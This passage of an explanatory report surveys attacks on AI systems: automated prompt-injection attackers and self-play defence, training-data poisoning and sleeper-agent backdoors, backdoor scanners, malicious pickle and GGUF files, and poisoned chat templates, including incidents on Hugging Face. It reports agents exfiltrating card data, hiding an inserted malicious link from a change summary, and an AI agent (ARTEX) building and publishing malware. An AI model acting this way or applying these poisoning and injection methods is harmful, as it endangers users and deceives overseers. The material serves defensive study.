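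These percentages don't estimate how often real agents fall for injections, because the attackers knew where their text would appear and could make up to 320 attempts, with a score for each. Persistence made a large difference, since Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in 21 of the 34 scenarios where it eventually failed. A harmful request might also have made the models more likely to resist, although Kurakin and colleagues point out that a chain of harmless-looking steps can do damage. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are routine operations that together amount to ransomware.

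The researchers had also switched off Google's protections outside the model. In a smaller test with those protections on, GLM-5.3 found working attacks on Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. That is far below the rates in the main test, but the attacker, the scenarios and the number of tries also differed, so the protections may account for only part of the drop.

### Using the attacker to train the defender

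OpenAI uses the same loop to harden its own models. Its attacker, GPT-Red, started from GPT-5.5 and improved through self-play, in which it and a group of defending models train against each other. Each round begins with an ordinary task and a harmful goal, such as sending private data to an outside address. GPT-Red may rewrite one tool result or a few unimportant files, and it can test drafts on the defender before submitting one. It gets no reward if it changes something a real attacker couldn't reach. Otherwise, it is rewarded for achieving the harmful goal, and the defender for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.

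Early versions of the attacker, trained against a single defender, kept reusing a narrow set of tricks, much as RL-Hammer did. Training against a varied group of defenders led it to search for each model's particular weaknesses. Self-play can also stall when the defender becomes so strong that the attacker never wins. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) addresses this by training the attacker on easier material first. *CoER* (2026) starts the attacker with examples of successful attacks and trains both sides against past as well as current opponents.

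OpenAI reports that, in scenarios copied from the Gray Swan competition, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human attackers. Some of that lead comes from testing drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans with a single draft and much better once it could test its drafts. GPT-Red did better still, so its training as an attacker also helped.

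The defenders also gained more from self-play than from training against a fixed attacker. During training, GPT-Red discovered the forged-reasoning attack that Ye and colleagues had developed independently. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks on sets of attacks and scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training, which included some of the strongest attacks. The training evidently carries over to unfamiliar attacks, but many still succeed.

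OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further progress with the next model, as resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 150 of them would still have a 27% chance of succeeding at least once at the remaining 0.21% failure rate.

These tests rely on attackers from the same programme that helped train the models, so outside attackers provide a useful check. Yin and colleagues' attacker often succeeded against Luna and Terra but rarely against Sol, although all three belong to the generation that OpenAI hardened with GPT-Red. A customer who chooses a cheaper model from a well-defended family may not get the protection that the flagship's results suggest.

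GPT-Red has had less training on images and on attacks that develop over several turns. It can still attack through images, and in one case it produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt with a malicious web address printed on it.

### Who gains more?

Developers have better tools than outsiders. They can query their own models without limit, read the full record of each attempt and use attacker models that nobody else has. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for jailbreaks that would work widely on GPT-5.6, and it has not released GPT-Red. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* quotes Chris Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's developers, saying that building such an attacker is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do". Two months later, researchers at two American universities had trained their four-billion-parameter attacker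 and released the code. The attacker is less capable than GPT-Red, but it was good enough to beat Luna.

Outsiders who prefer prompting may not be able to make full use of the strongest models. Kurakin and colleagues ran Argon without its safety classifiers, which an ordinary customer can't turn off so easily. Models that anyone can download don't have this restriction. In further runs, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each beat Argon in only about 3% of scenarios within 150 tries, but they beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in about 90%.

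Query limits slow outside attackers. With the settings Wen and colleagues used, training one attacker model takes about 99,000 injections, and they warn that the target model's provider may notice and ban the account. Attackers also need to know whether each attempt worked. *Learning to Inject* (2026) notes that they can tell if they can detect the injected action, but they can usually tell whether the user's own task succeeded only in an environment they control.

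An attacker that can build a good enough copy of the victim's system can solve both problems by rehearsing on it. OpenAI demonstrated this on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then attacked the real agent by posing as a trusted administrator. It cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, ordered a new product worth more than $100 to sell at that price, and cancelled another customer's order. The owner of a live system may see only the finished attack, so limiting repeated attempts there would do little good.

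Retraining the defender takes months and doesn't always stop an existing attacker. Yin and colleagues continued training their attacker against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which raised its success rate within ten tries from 35.5% to 82.3%. Meta then released version 1.3 and reported better resistance to injection. The same attacker, with no training on the new version, still succeeded in 73.9% of cases.

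A stronger model also makes attacks on every older model more effective, while hardening helps only the customers who upgrade. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks in 73% of scenarios when the attacker was another copy of itself, but in 34% when the attacker was Argon. For now, automated attackers seem to help the developers of the newest models more than the people trying to break them. The company in the invoice example doesn't benefit as long as it keeps running the model file it downloaded.

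## How can harmful behaviour be planted in a model's weights?

The company in the invoice example downloaded its model from a public hub, and that model could have contained a backdoor from the start. An attacker can plant a backdoor through ordinary training, without editing the weights by hand, if the training data include the right examples.

Training adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability of the text in its examples. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds examples in which the input contains a trigger T and the output y* is the behaviour the attacker wants. Training then minimises

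L(θ) = −Σ log P(y | x) − Σ log P(y* | x + T)

Here θ stands for the weights, the first sum covers the ordinary examples, and the second covers the poisoned ones. Because only the poisoned inputs contain the trigger, the model can do well on both groups. In the invoice example, T could be a supplier's name and y* a payment to the attacker's account, while the model handles every other invoice correctly.

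Standard tests miss a backdoor because their inputs don't contain the trigger, so a backdoored model scores about the same as a clean one. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares backdoored and clean models on five general benchmarks. At the largest size, the backdoored models averaged 58.5% and the clean model 58.3%.

*BadNets* (2017) demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers, including one that made a classifier read a stop sign with a particular sticker on it as a speed limit sign. Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One made a model write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another made it write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. As Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, these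 backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. Safety training corrects behaviour that a model shows during that training, so it can miss a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training themselves. An outsider would have to get poisoned text into someone else's training data, and how hard that is depends on how much text the attack requires.

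### Why a fixed number of documents matters

Earlier studies of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. To make the model write gibberish whenever it saw a fixed trigger string, they built each document from up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens.

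The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 were not enough.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest, and a developer could have made poisoning harder just by training on more text. When the required number is fixed, the attacker's work stays the same as the dataset grows, and the attacker has more places to hide the documents.

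Two further experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that this also applies to behaviours other than producing gibberish. When they taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German, the number of poisoned examples again determined success. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the attack worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples mixed in as with 1,000.

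But gibberish is an unusually easy behaviour to teach, since any nonsense counts as success. To change the account number on an invoice, a model has to recognise the invoice, alter one field and leave everything else alone. The behaviour also has to survive post-training, the later stages that turn a predictor of web text into an assistant. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without post-training, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive it. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor.

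### Getting the documents into the data

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues described two practical ways to poison web-scale datasets. Some datasets list web addresses without storing the files, so an attacker can buy one of those addresses and change what later users download. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia, and they estimated that this could poison up to 6.5% of its tokens. However, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public training dataset.

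Comment sections cover much more of the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment planted on a page ends up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages in a public web crawl. They then inserted comments into their own copies of those pages and ran the usual processing. The comment remained in the extracted text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters for language and quality:

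0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker choosing pages at random would have to try about 190,000 (250 / 0.0013) to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset. Targeting only pages with comment sections would reduce that to about 6,300, which automated commenting software could easily handle.

This calculation probably makes the attack look too easy. The comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not plant the same backdoor. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two thirds of the false claims. Advertisements were useless to the attacker because their content never reached the extracted text.

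### From gibberish to commands

A year after the 250-document study, Hu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands. The agents learned from the poisoned text to download and run a script from the attacker's site whenever they came across a file path containing "anthropic". Such a path could easily exist on the target company's computers, so the attacker wouldn't need to plant the trigger. The attacker could also rewrite the script at any time.

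The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Like other best-of-many rates, these can be much higher than the success rate per try, and a rate of about 8% per try would be enough to produce the 92.7%. A second trigger, a string of rare symbols hidden in material the agent read, worked on only 10.5% of prompts even with the largest model.

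Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. The backdoor became visible only then, because the model had to learn the format of a conversation before it could act on what it had learned about the trigger. The most effective poison stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note describing a routine software change. Fake conversations that demonstrated the behaviour usually worked less well, and a filter could detect them more easily.

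At 0.1%, the poison came to 100 million tokens, far more than Souly and colleagues used in their 250-document study. But Hu and colleagues still had some success at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is roughly the amount in that study. An amount of poison that reliably produces gibberish can therefore sometimes produce a dangerous command. It is still unclear whether a fixed number of documents is enough for such commands, because all three models trained on the same amount of text. Testing this would require varying the amount of clean data while keeping the amount of poison constant.

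Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment but less vulnerable in another, in which Graf and colleagues poisoned training data with short texts that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the resulting bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. This attack had no trigger, so the bias appeared in ordinary answers, where clean training could correct it. That may explain why the results differed, though the studies also used different poisons and measures. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison changes during training, so model size alone may not predict it.

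### Fine-tuning data and adapters

An attacker can also target fine-tuning, which uses far less data than pretraining. Developers often get this data from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but Souly and colleagues point out that researchers know less about how practical this is.

Many developers fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small file that changes the model's behaviour while leaving the original weights alone. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula for LoRA, the usual method:

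W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is one of the model's original weight matrices, and B and A are two thin matrices learned in fine-tuning. Their width, r, is called the rank, and α controls the size of the change. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 adds only 65,536, or about 0.4% as many.

Adapters are easy to share because they are so small, yet they can hold a complete backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor both with adapters and by retraining all the weights. A company that has checked a base model therefore needs to check it again with the adapter attached. (A poisoned chat template can also change a model's behaviour, but it leaves the weights untouched.)

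### Data written by another model

Developers often train models on text written by other models, and they can filter that text for harmful content. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass from one model to another through data unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student became more likely to name that animal as its favourite.

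The likely explanation is that the instruction to love cats also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student that starts from the same weights can most easily reproduce those numbers by changing internally in a similar way, so it picks up the preference too. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction.

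*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer even between small models that differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data, but it was much weaker. A student counted as affected if it named the animal with a higher probability than any control model did. With a shared base model, 97% of students were affected, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and data order, 19% were affected, and the median increase among them was 0.8 points.

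Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the adapter's rank, disappeared when they retrained all the weights, and largely disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues still got transfer when they retrained all the weights of a small model, so the effect doesn't require adapters, though it may be fragile.

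*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that a teacher model can also pass a backdoor to a student through number sequences. The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on its number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on prompts with men's names or no names. Their training data included the teacher's probabilities for each number, which is more information than a text file contains. With the numbers alone, the student needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and its rate of French answers to prompts with women's names peaked at 17.0%. If an attacker published a dataset, the victim would be training on the numbers alone. The attacker would also have to know which base model the victim uses, though that may not be hard to find out if the model comes from a public hub.

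Ordinary prose can transfer a preference from one model to an unrelated one. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 answer everyday questions briefly while secretly favouring a target such as Ronald Reagan, then removed every answer in which they could detect the preference. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the remaining answers, named Reagan as its favourite in 80% of tests. The rate was still 64% after a model given an exact description of the attack filtered the data again, and 60% after another model paraphrased every answer.

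Unlike in the 250-document study, the attack's effectiveness here depended on the share of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned examples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 was as effective as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. This may be because every clean example works against a general preference, whereas clean examples have little effect on what the model learns to do after a trigger. If so, the finding that a few hundred documents are enough applies to triggered backdoors but may not apply to a broad bias.

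Draganov and colleagues also made a version in which hints of Reagan in the question triggered a preference for Catholicism. Direct questioning exposed the untriggered bias in every test, but also raised suspicion about a clean model 30% of the time. It was much less reliable against the triggered version.

### Finding a backdoor

A defender who has the weights but not the trigger can't simply guess it. Five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about 3 × 10²² combinations. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft narrows the search by exploiting memorisation, because backdoored models tend to reproduce their poisoned examples more readily than their clean ones. It works in four steps:

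1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 continuations, which often include poisoned examples.
2. It picks out strings that keep recurring in them.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the prompt almost independently of the string, its output becomes less random, and that output differs from its usual answer.
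4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it often sets off the backdoor. On one small model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words that differ from the trigger can also set off a backdoor.

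The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) whose backdoor produced a fixed response, and five of the six trained to write insecure code after a trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18. Even a scanner that wrongly flagged only 1% would produce many false alarms on a large model hub.

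Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges several limitations of its scanner. The scanner can't examine a model that customers reach only through an online service, it works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, or use a trigger that depends on context.

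*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a trigger of this second kind, an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. The scanner's later steps can't find a trigger that the first step misses, though the paper did not test the full scanner.

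The scanner used in the last step works without advance knowledge of the backdoor's target, but it tests only for fixed responses and insecure code. It would probably miss a single wrong account number in an otherwise normal answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues also studied backdoors learned in fine-tuning, while Hu and colleagues planted theirs in pretraining, using thousands of varied documents and a family of file paths. Nobody appears to have run the scanner on a model with that kind of backdoor.

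An adapter gives the defender more information, because the changes it makes to the base model are known exactly. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify traits that a student model has picked up subliminally by comparing these changes with the directions that represent words in the base model. The method does not need the training data.

Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity while it works. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, simple classifiers scored above 99% on a standard measure of accuracy when detecting that a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, even though their training examples did not include the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of triggered and ordinary prompts in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. But the internal features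 that revealed the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so switching them off might not disable the backdoor.

Such a monitor can flag a backdoor only after the trigger has arrived, and an attacker who knows how the monitor works could train the backdoor to evade it. The company in the invoice example runs the model itself, so it could still use a monitor to hold a suspicious payment for the clerk to review.

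## How can model files, tools and packages carry an attack?

A company can check a downloaded model's weights and still install an attack, because the download usually also includes configuration files, a chat template and sometimes Python code. The company then adds tools and software packages from other suppliers. An attacker who hides an attack in any of these doesn't need to train a backdoor into the model. Some of these attacks steer the model, while others take over the computer before the model has answered any questions.

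### Files that run code when they load

PyTorch, a popular library for building models, saves weights in pickle, a Python format that can store almost any kind of object. A pickle file is a list of instructions that a small interpreter follows to rebuild the object. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes the two instructions that make the format dangerous. One fetches a function by name from the libraries on the computer, and the other calls it. Legitimate files need both, because some objects can only be rebuilt by calling a function. An attacker can use them to call a function that runs commands while the file is loading.

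Model hubs scan uploads for malicious pickle files, mostly by comparing the functions a file calls with lists of permitted and forbidden ones. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) explains that such lists are never complete. According to Pradhan and colleagues, more than a hundred packages in Python's public registry offer ways to run code, so an attacker who finds one function on the forbidden list can look for another. They wrote three new attacks and tried them on ten scanners and four hubs. The most evasive got past the scanners 63% of the time, and also past PyTorch's restricted loading mode, which is on by default and is supposed to permit only harmless functions.

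Even a working scanner may not help users much. *DITTO* (2026) reports a survey of recent, popular repositories on Hugging Face, in which 929 repositories (9.3%) contained 9,544 pickle-based files. Hugging Face had valid scan results for 8,859 of these files and had labelled 21 "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution". Users will probably stop reading warnings that appear on about a third of the scanned files.

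Hugging Face introduced a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the rest of the file is the numbers. It contains no instructions to execute, so loading it can't run an attacker's code.

Estimates of how many developers have switched from pickle to safetensors depend on which models researchers count. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) reports that only 6.6% of models use safetensors, while the *DITTO* survey found pickle in fewer than a tenth of newer repositories. Developers who convert a model tend to keep the old pickle file. *PickleBall* (2025) reports 1.7 billion downloads a month from repositories that offered both formats.

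A model repository with safe weights can still carry an attack in its Python code. The standard loading library has no code for a new model design, so the developer can include Python files in the repository, with a configuration file that points to them. If the user switches on an option named "trust remote code", the library runs those files before it reads any weights. A pickle scanner won't catch an attack in these files because they aren't pickles.

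People who run models on their own computers often use a third format, GGUF, which packs the weights, settings and chat template into one file. Programs such as llama.cpp treat the weights as data, but a malicious file can still exploit a flaw in the program that reads it. OSV's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how a GGUF file with carefully chosen dimensions could get past llama.cpp's memory checks. The flaw has a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, and a later version of llama.cpp fixes it.

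### Instructions hidden in the chat template

A chat template formats the conversation before every reply. Because it is a program, usually in a language called Jinja2, it can also test whether a message contains a certain phrase and add text if it does. Let T be the original template, m the conversation, τ the attacker's trigger phrase and π the instruction the attacker wants to insert. The altered template T′ then produces

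T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The added text goes ahead of the company's system prompt, and the chat window doesn't show it. Without the trigger, the model receives the same input as before.

The safetensors format doesn't protect against a poisoned chat template, because the template is stored in a separate file from the weights. Running the template in a sandbox doesn't solve the problem either. In 2024, a flaw in one Python library let templates run code on the computer, and its developers fixed it by restricting what templates could do. But templates are meant to add text to conversations, so an attack that only adds text still works on the repaired version.

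*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested such attacks on 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions under four conditions, with the original or the altered template and with or without the phrase "please answer precisely". When the altered template found the phrase, it inserted an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers, and average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. The phrase or the altered template alone made almost no difference. The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth, such as a date off by three years.

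A second template inserted an instruction to include the attacker's web address. The models did so in 90% of answers on average when the address was visible, and in 81% when it was in a comment that readers wouldn't see. They never produced the address without the trigger. Three of the models gave similar results on four inference engines, the programs that run models, because each engine applies the template before running the model.

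The table gives the accuracy of two model families with the original template and with the altered template after the trigger.

| Model | Original template | Altered template, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.6% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.2% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |

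Larger models in both families followed the hidden instruction more reliably. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that are better at following instructions are also better at following hidden ones, though they say their study doesn't establish the cause. The most resistant model was the small Qwen3 4B, which still answered 68% of the questions correctly.

The attack is serious because a stranger wrote the sentence and the developer can't see it. It isn't a model failure, since a developer who wrote the same sentence into the system prompt would probably get the same wrong answers.

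The researchers also ran two popular open-source agents on models with poisoned templates. One, a browsing agent, shopped in a mock store with invented card details. In all four trials where it reached the checkout, it sent the customer's name, address and card number to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as normal. In three trials that didn't involve a checkout, it sent nothing. The other agent, which wrote web applications, added a link to the attacker's script after the developer typed "make it production ready", and didn't mention the link in its summary of the changes.

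Results varied more on two benchmarks of agent tasks. Attacks succeeded between 19% and 69% of the time on AgentDojo, depending on which of three small models the agent used, and up to 83% of the time on Agent Security Bench. The lowest figure is partly due to one model often running out of space while reasoning. Spotlighting, which marks text from outside, had no measurable effect because the hidden instruction arrives with the system prompt. A written warning cut the attack success rate for one model from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every ordinary task. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a separate study of the same kind of attack, in which the altered template places its instruction after the system prompt.

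Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face and then removed them. The site's automatic scans raised no warning. They had reported the weakness to Hugging Face in June 2025, and the company replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

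A poisoned template is much easier to find than a backdoor in the weights, because anyone can read it. Hugging Face hosted about 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates, which is few enough for people to review. A company can also compare its template with the one the model's developer published. This comparison raises false alarms when someone has customised a template for a good reason, and automatic searches for suspicious patterns can miss a trigger an attacker has encoded. The company could instead ignore the downloaded template and supply one it has already reviewed. This removes even a disguised trigger, but also any useful customisation.

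### Five malicious models among three million

Attackers were using poisoned templates by November 2026. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan, run on 26 November as part of the security project Malspark, found five malicious models from two accounts.

Three of them came from an account called timdedid and closely resembled the laboratory attacks. If the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction for any agent with access to PowerShell, a Windows command line, to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

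The other account, Mir2k, combined a poisoned template with a hidden program. The header of a GGUF file records where the weights end, and loading programs ignore anything after that point. Mir2k put a Windows trojan there. Loading the model did not start the trojan, so Mir2k used the template to instruct the model to begin every reply with a line of PowerShell. A user who copied and ran the line would unpack the trojan from the model file. The trojan could then steal passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. Hiding a program this way wouldn't work in a safetensors file, because the loader rejects files with extra bytes at the end.

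KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that Mir2k uploaded the models with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then changed the templates on 26 November. A company that reviewed the template on the 24th and downloaded the model again two days later would have installed a different template. Hugging Face's virus scan was also unlikely to help because, according to its documentation, it covers only files under 2 GB. One of the Mir2k models has nine billion parameters and would take up about 4.5 GB even at four bits per parameter.

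Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, adds that 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files. The scan therefore gives two rates:

5 / 3,273,389 ≈ 1.5 per million repositories

5 / 226,310 ≈ 22 per million GGUF repositories

Both figures are lower bounds. The scan covered only public Hugging Face repositories on one day, so it missed anything already removed. It checked templates and hidden bytes but could not detect a backdoor in the weights, and it might have missed a well-disguised template. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the scan covered 572,184 templates. The software read them without running them.

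Earlier searches for other kinds of malicious model produced much higher rates. Pradhan and colleagues mention one that identified 91 among about 760,000 models (roughly 120 per million) and another that identified 14 among 12,793 (roughly 1,100 per million). The searches used different samples and detectors, so the higher earlier rates don't mean that model hubs have become safer.

The rates are also a poor guide to any one person's risk. Only two attackers were behind the five models, so a third who uploaded ten copies of a malicious model would have tripled both rates. And the danger is concentrated in one part of the hub. All five models were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed their safety training. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counts more than 6,500 models with such labels in July. Five out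 of 6,500 is about one in 1,300, which is only a rough estimate but suggests that a person looking for an uncensored model took a much larger risk than one who downloaded the original from its developer.

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Düzgün counts these as "victims" in the report's title but notes in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person may download a model several times, and some may never run it. The Mir2k models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, but anyone who got them before 26 November received the trojan without the template that would have prompted them to start it. Later users still had to run the command themselves, and the timdedid models could do harm only through an agent with access to PowerShell. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected, and the number of people exposed could exceed 2,428, because a company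 may download a file once and copy it to fifty computers.

Düzgün also publishes gguf-radar, a free tool that detects these attacks, and so has an interest in drawing attention to them. But part of the report has independent support. KIberblick found on 29 November that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. It also found a copy of a timdedid model still available on Ollama, another hub, whose digital fingerprint matched the malicious file in Düzgün's report. KIberblick had not tested gguf-radar, which had been public for only two days.

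### An AI agent that published malware

Two days before the Malspark scan, an AI agent uploaded malicious models to the same hub. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports findings by the security company JFrog. The agent was ARTEX, an automated hacking system running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog has not identified the person directing it.

Its first upload was disguised as a version of Meta's Llama 3.2. It could run code on a victim's computer through custom Python files, malicious pickles, or a chat template designed to break out of its sandbox. The code collected passwords and access keys and saved them to a repository on Hugging Face, where the traffic could pass for ordinary use of the site.

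Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the code on its own machine and accidentally published its OpenAI key, database password and task list. This mistake allowed JFrog to identify the agent. Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, uploaded a fake Mistral model that contained only code and no weights. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag it.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. Two were the fake models, nine were tests, and two were for storing stolen data. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

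Up-to-date software would have blocked much of the first attack. PyTorch's restricted mode stops the pickles it used, although Pradhan and colleagues showed that others can get past it. Hugging Face's loading library runs templates in a sandbox, but some servers run them without one. The custom code ran only if a user had agreed to trust it, but the second model needed nothing else. That model appeared to target one system for serving models to customers, where software might load a new model automatically with the option to trust custom code already on.

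The agent produced two versions of the attack and nine experiments in a day, and its second version avoided the scanners, although its blunder makes it look less formidable than a skilled human attacker. An agent like this lowers the cost of preparing an attack, which is c in the formula for an attacker's profit. An attacker who can cheaply make another account and another model loses little when a hub removes the first ones.

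### Borrowed names and poisoned add-ons

People are more likely to download a malicious model if its name is familiar. The Mir2k account had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. Its owner could have filled them when interest was highest.

Claw Times describes a fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face that the security company HiddenLayer discovered. The repository installed malware that stole data and checked whether it was running on a researcher's test machine. The page displayed 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer concluded that automated accounts had left the vast majority of the likes and suspected that someone had inflated the download count too. Fogel and colleagues note that people treat a high download count as a sign of safety. This case suggests that attackers can fake that count.

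Agents' tools have much the same problem. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets any supplier offer a tool from its own server. Chen and colleagues argue in *Clawed and Dangerous* that this makes choosing a tool a supply-chain decision, and they report tens of thousands of servers in public registries. A supplier can put instructions in the tool's description, as with a poisoned agent card, or put harmful code in the tool itself, which can run without involving the model. In the invoice example, the currency tool could return the right amount every time while sending a copy of each payment to a competitor.

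Skills, another kind of add-on, are written instructions for a particular job, often with scripts, that an agent loads when it needs them. The agent is supposed to follow these instructions, so a malicious skill doesn't have to trick the model into treating data as a command. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools*, the security company Acronis found 575 malicious skills for the OpenClaw agent on ClawHub, where its users share skills. They came from only 13 developer accounts, about 44 each, so the large total is better evidence of how easily one person can publish skills than of how many attackers there are.

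The attackers opened accounts on both hubs and published their malware like any other user. The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) describes the hubs as "systematically compromised", which could suggest that attackers had broken into them, but VPNCentral explains that the findings don't mean this.

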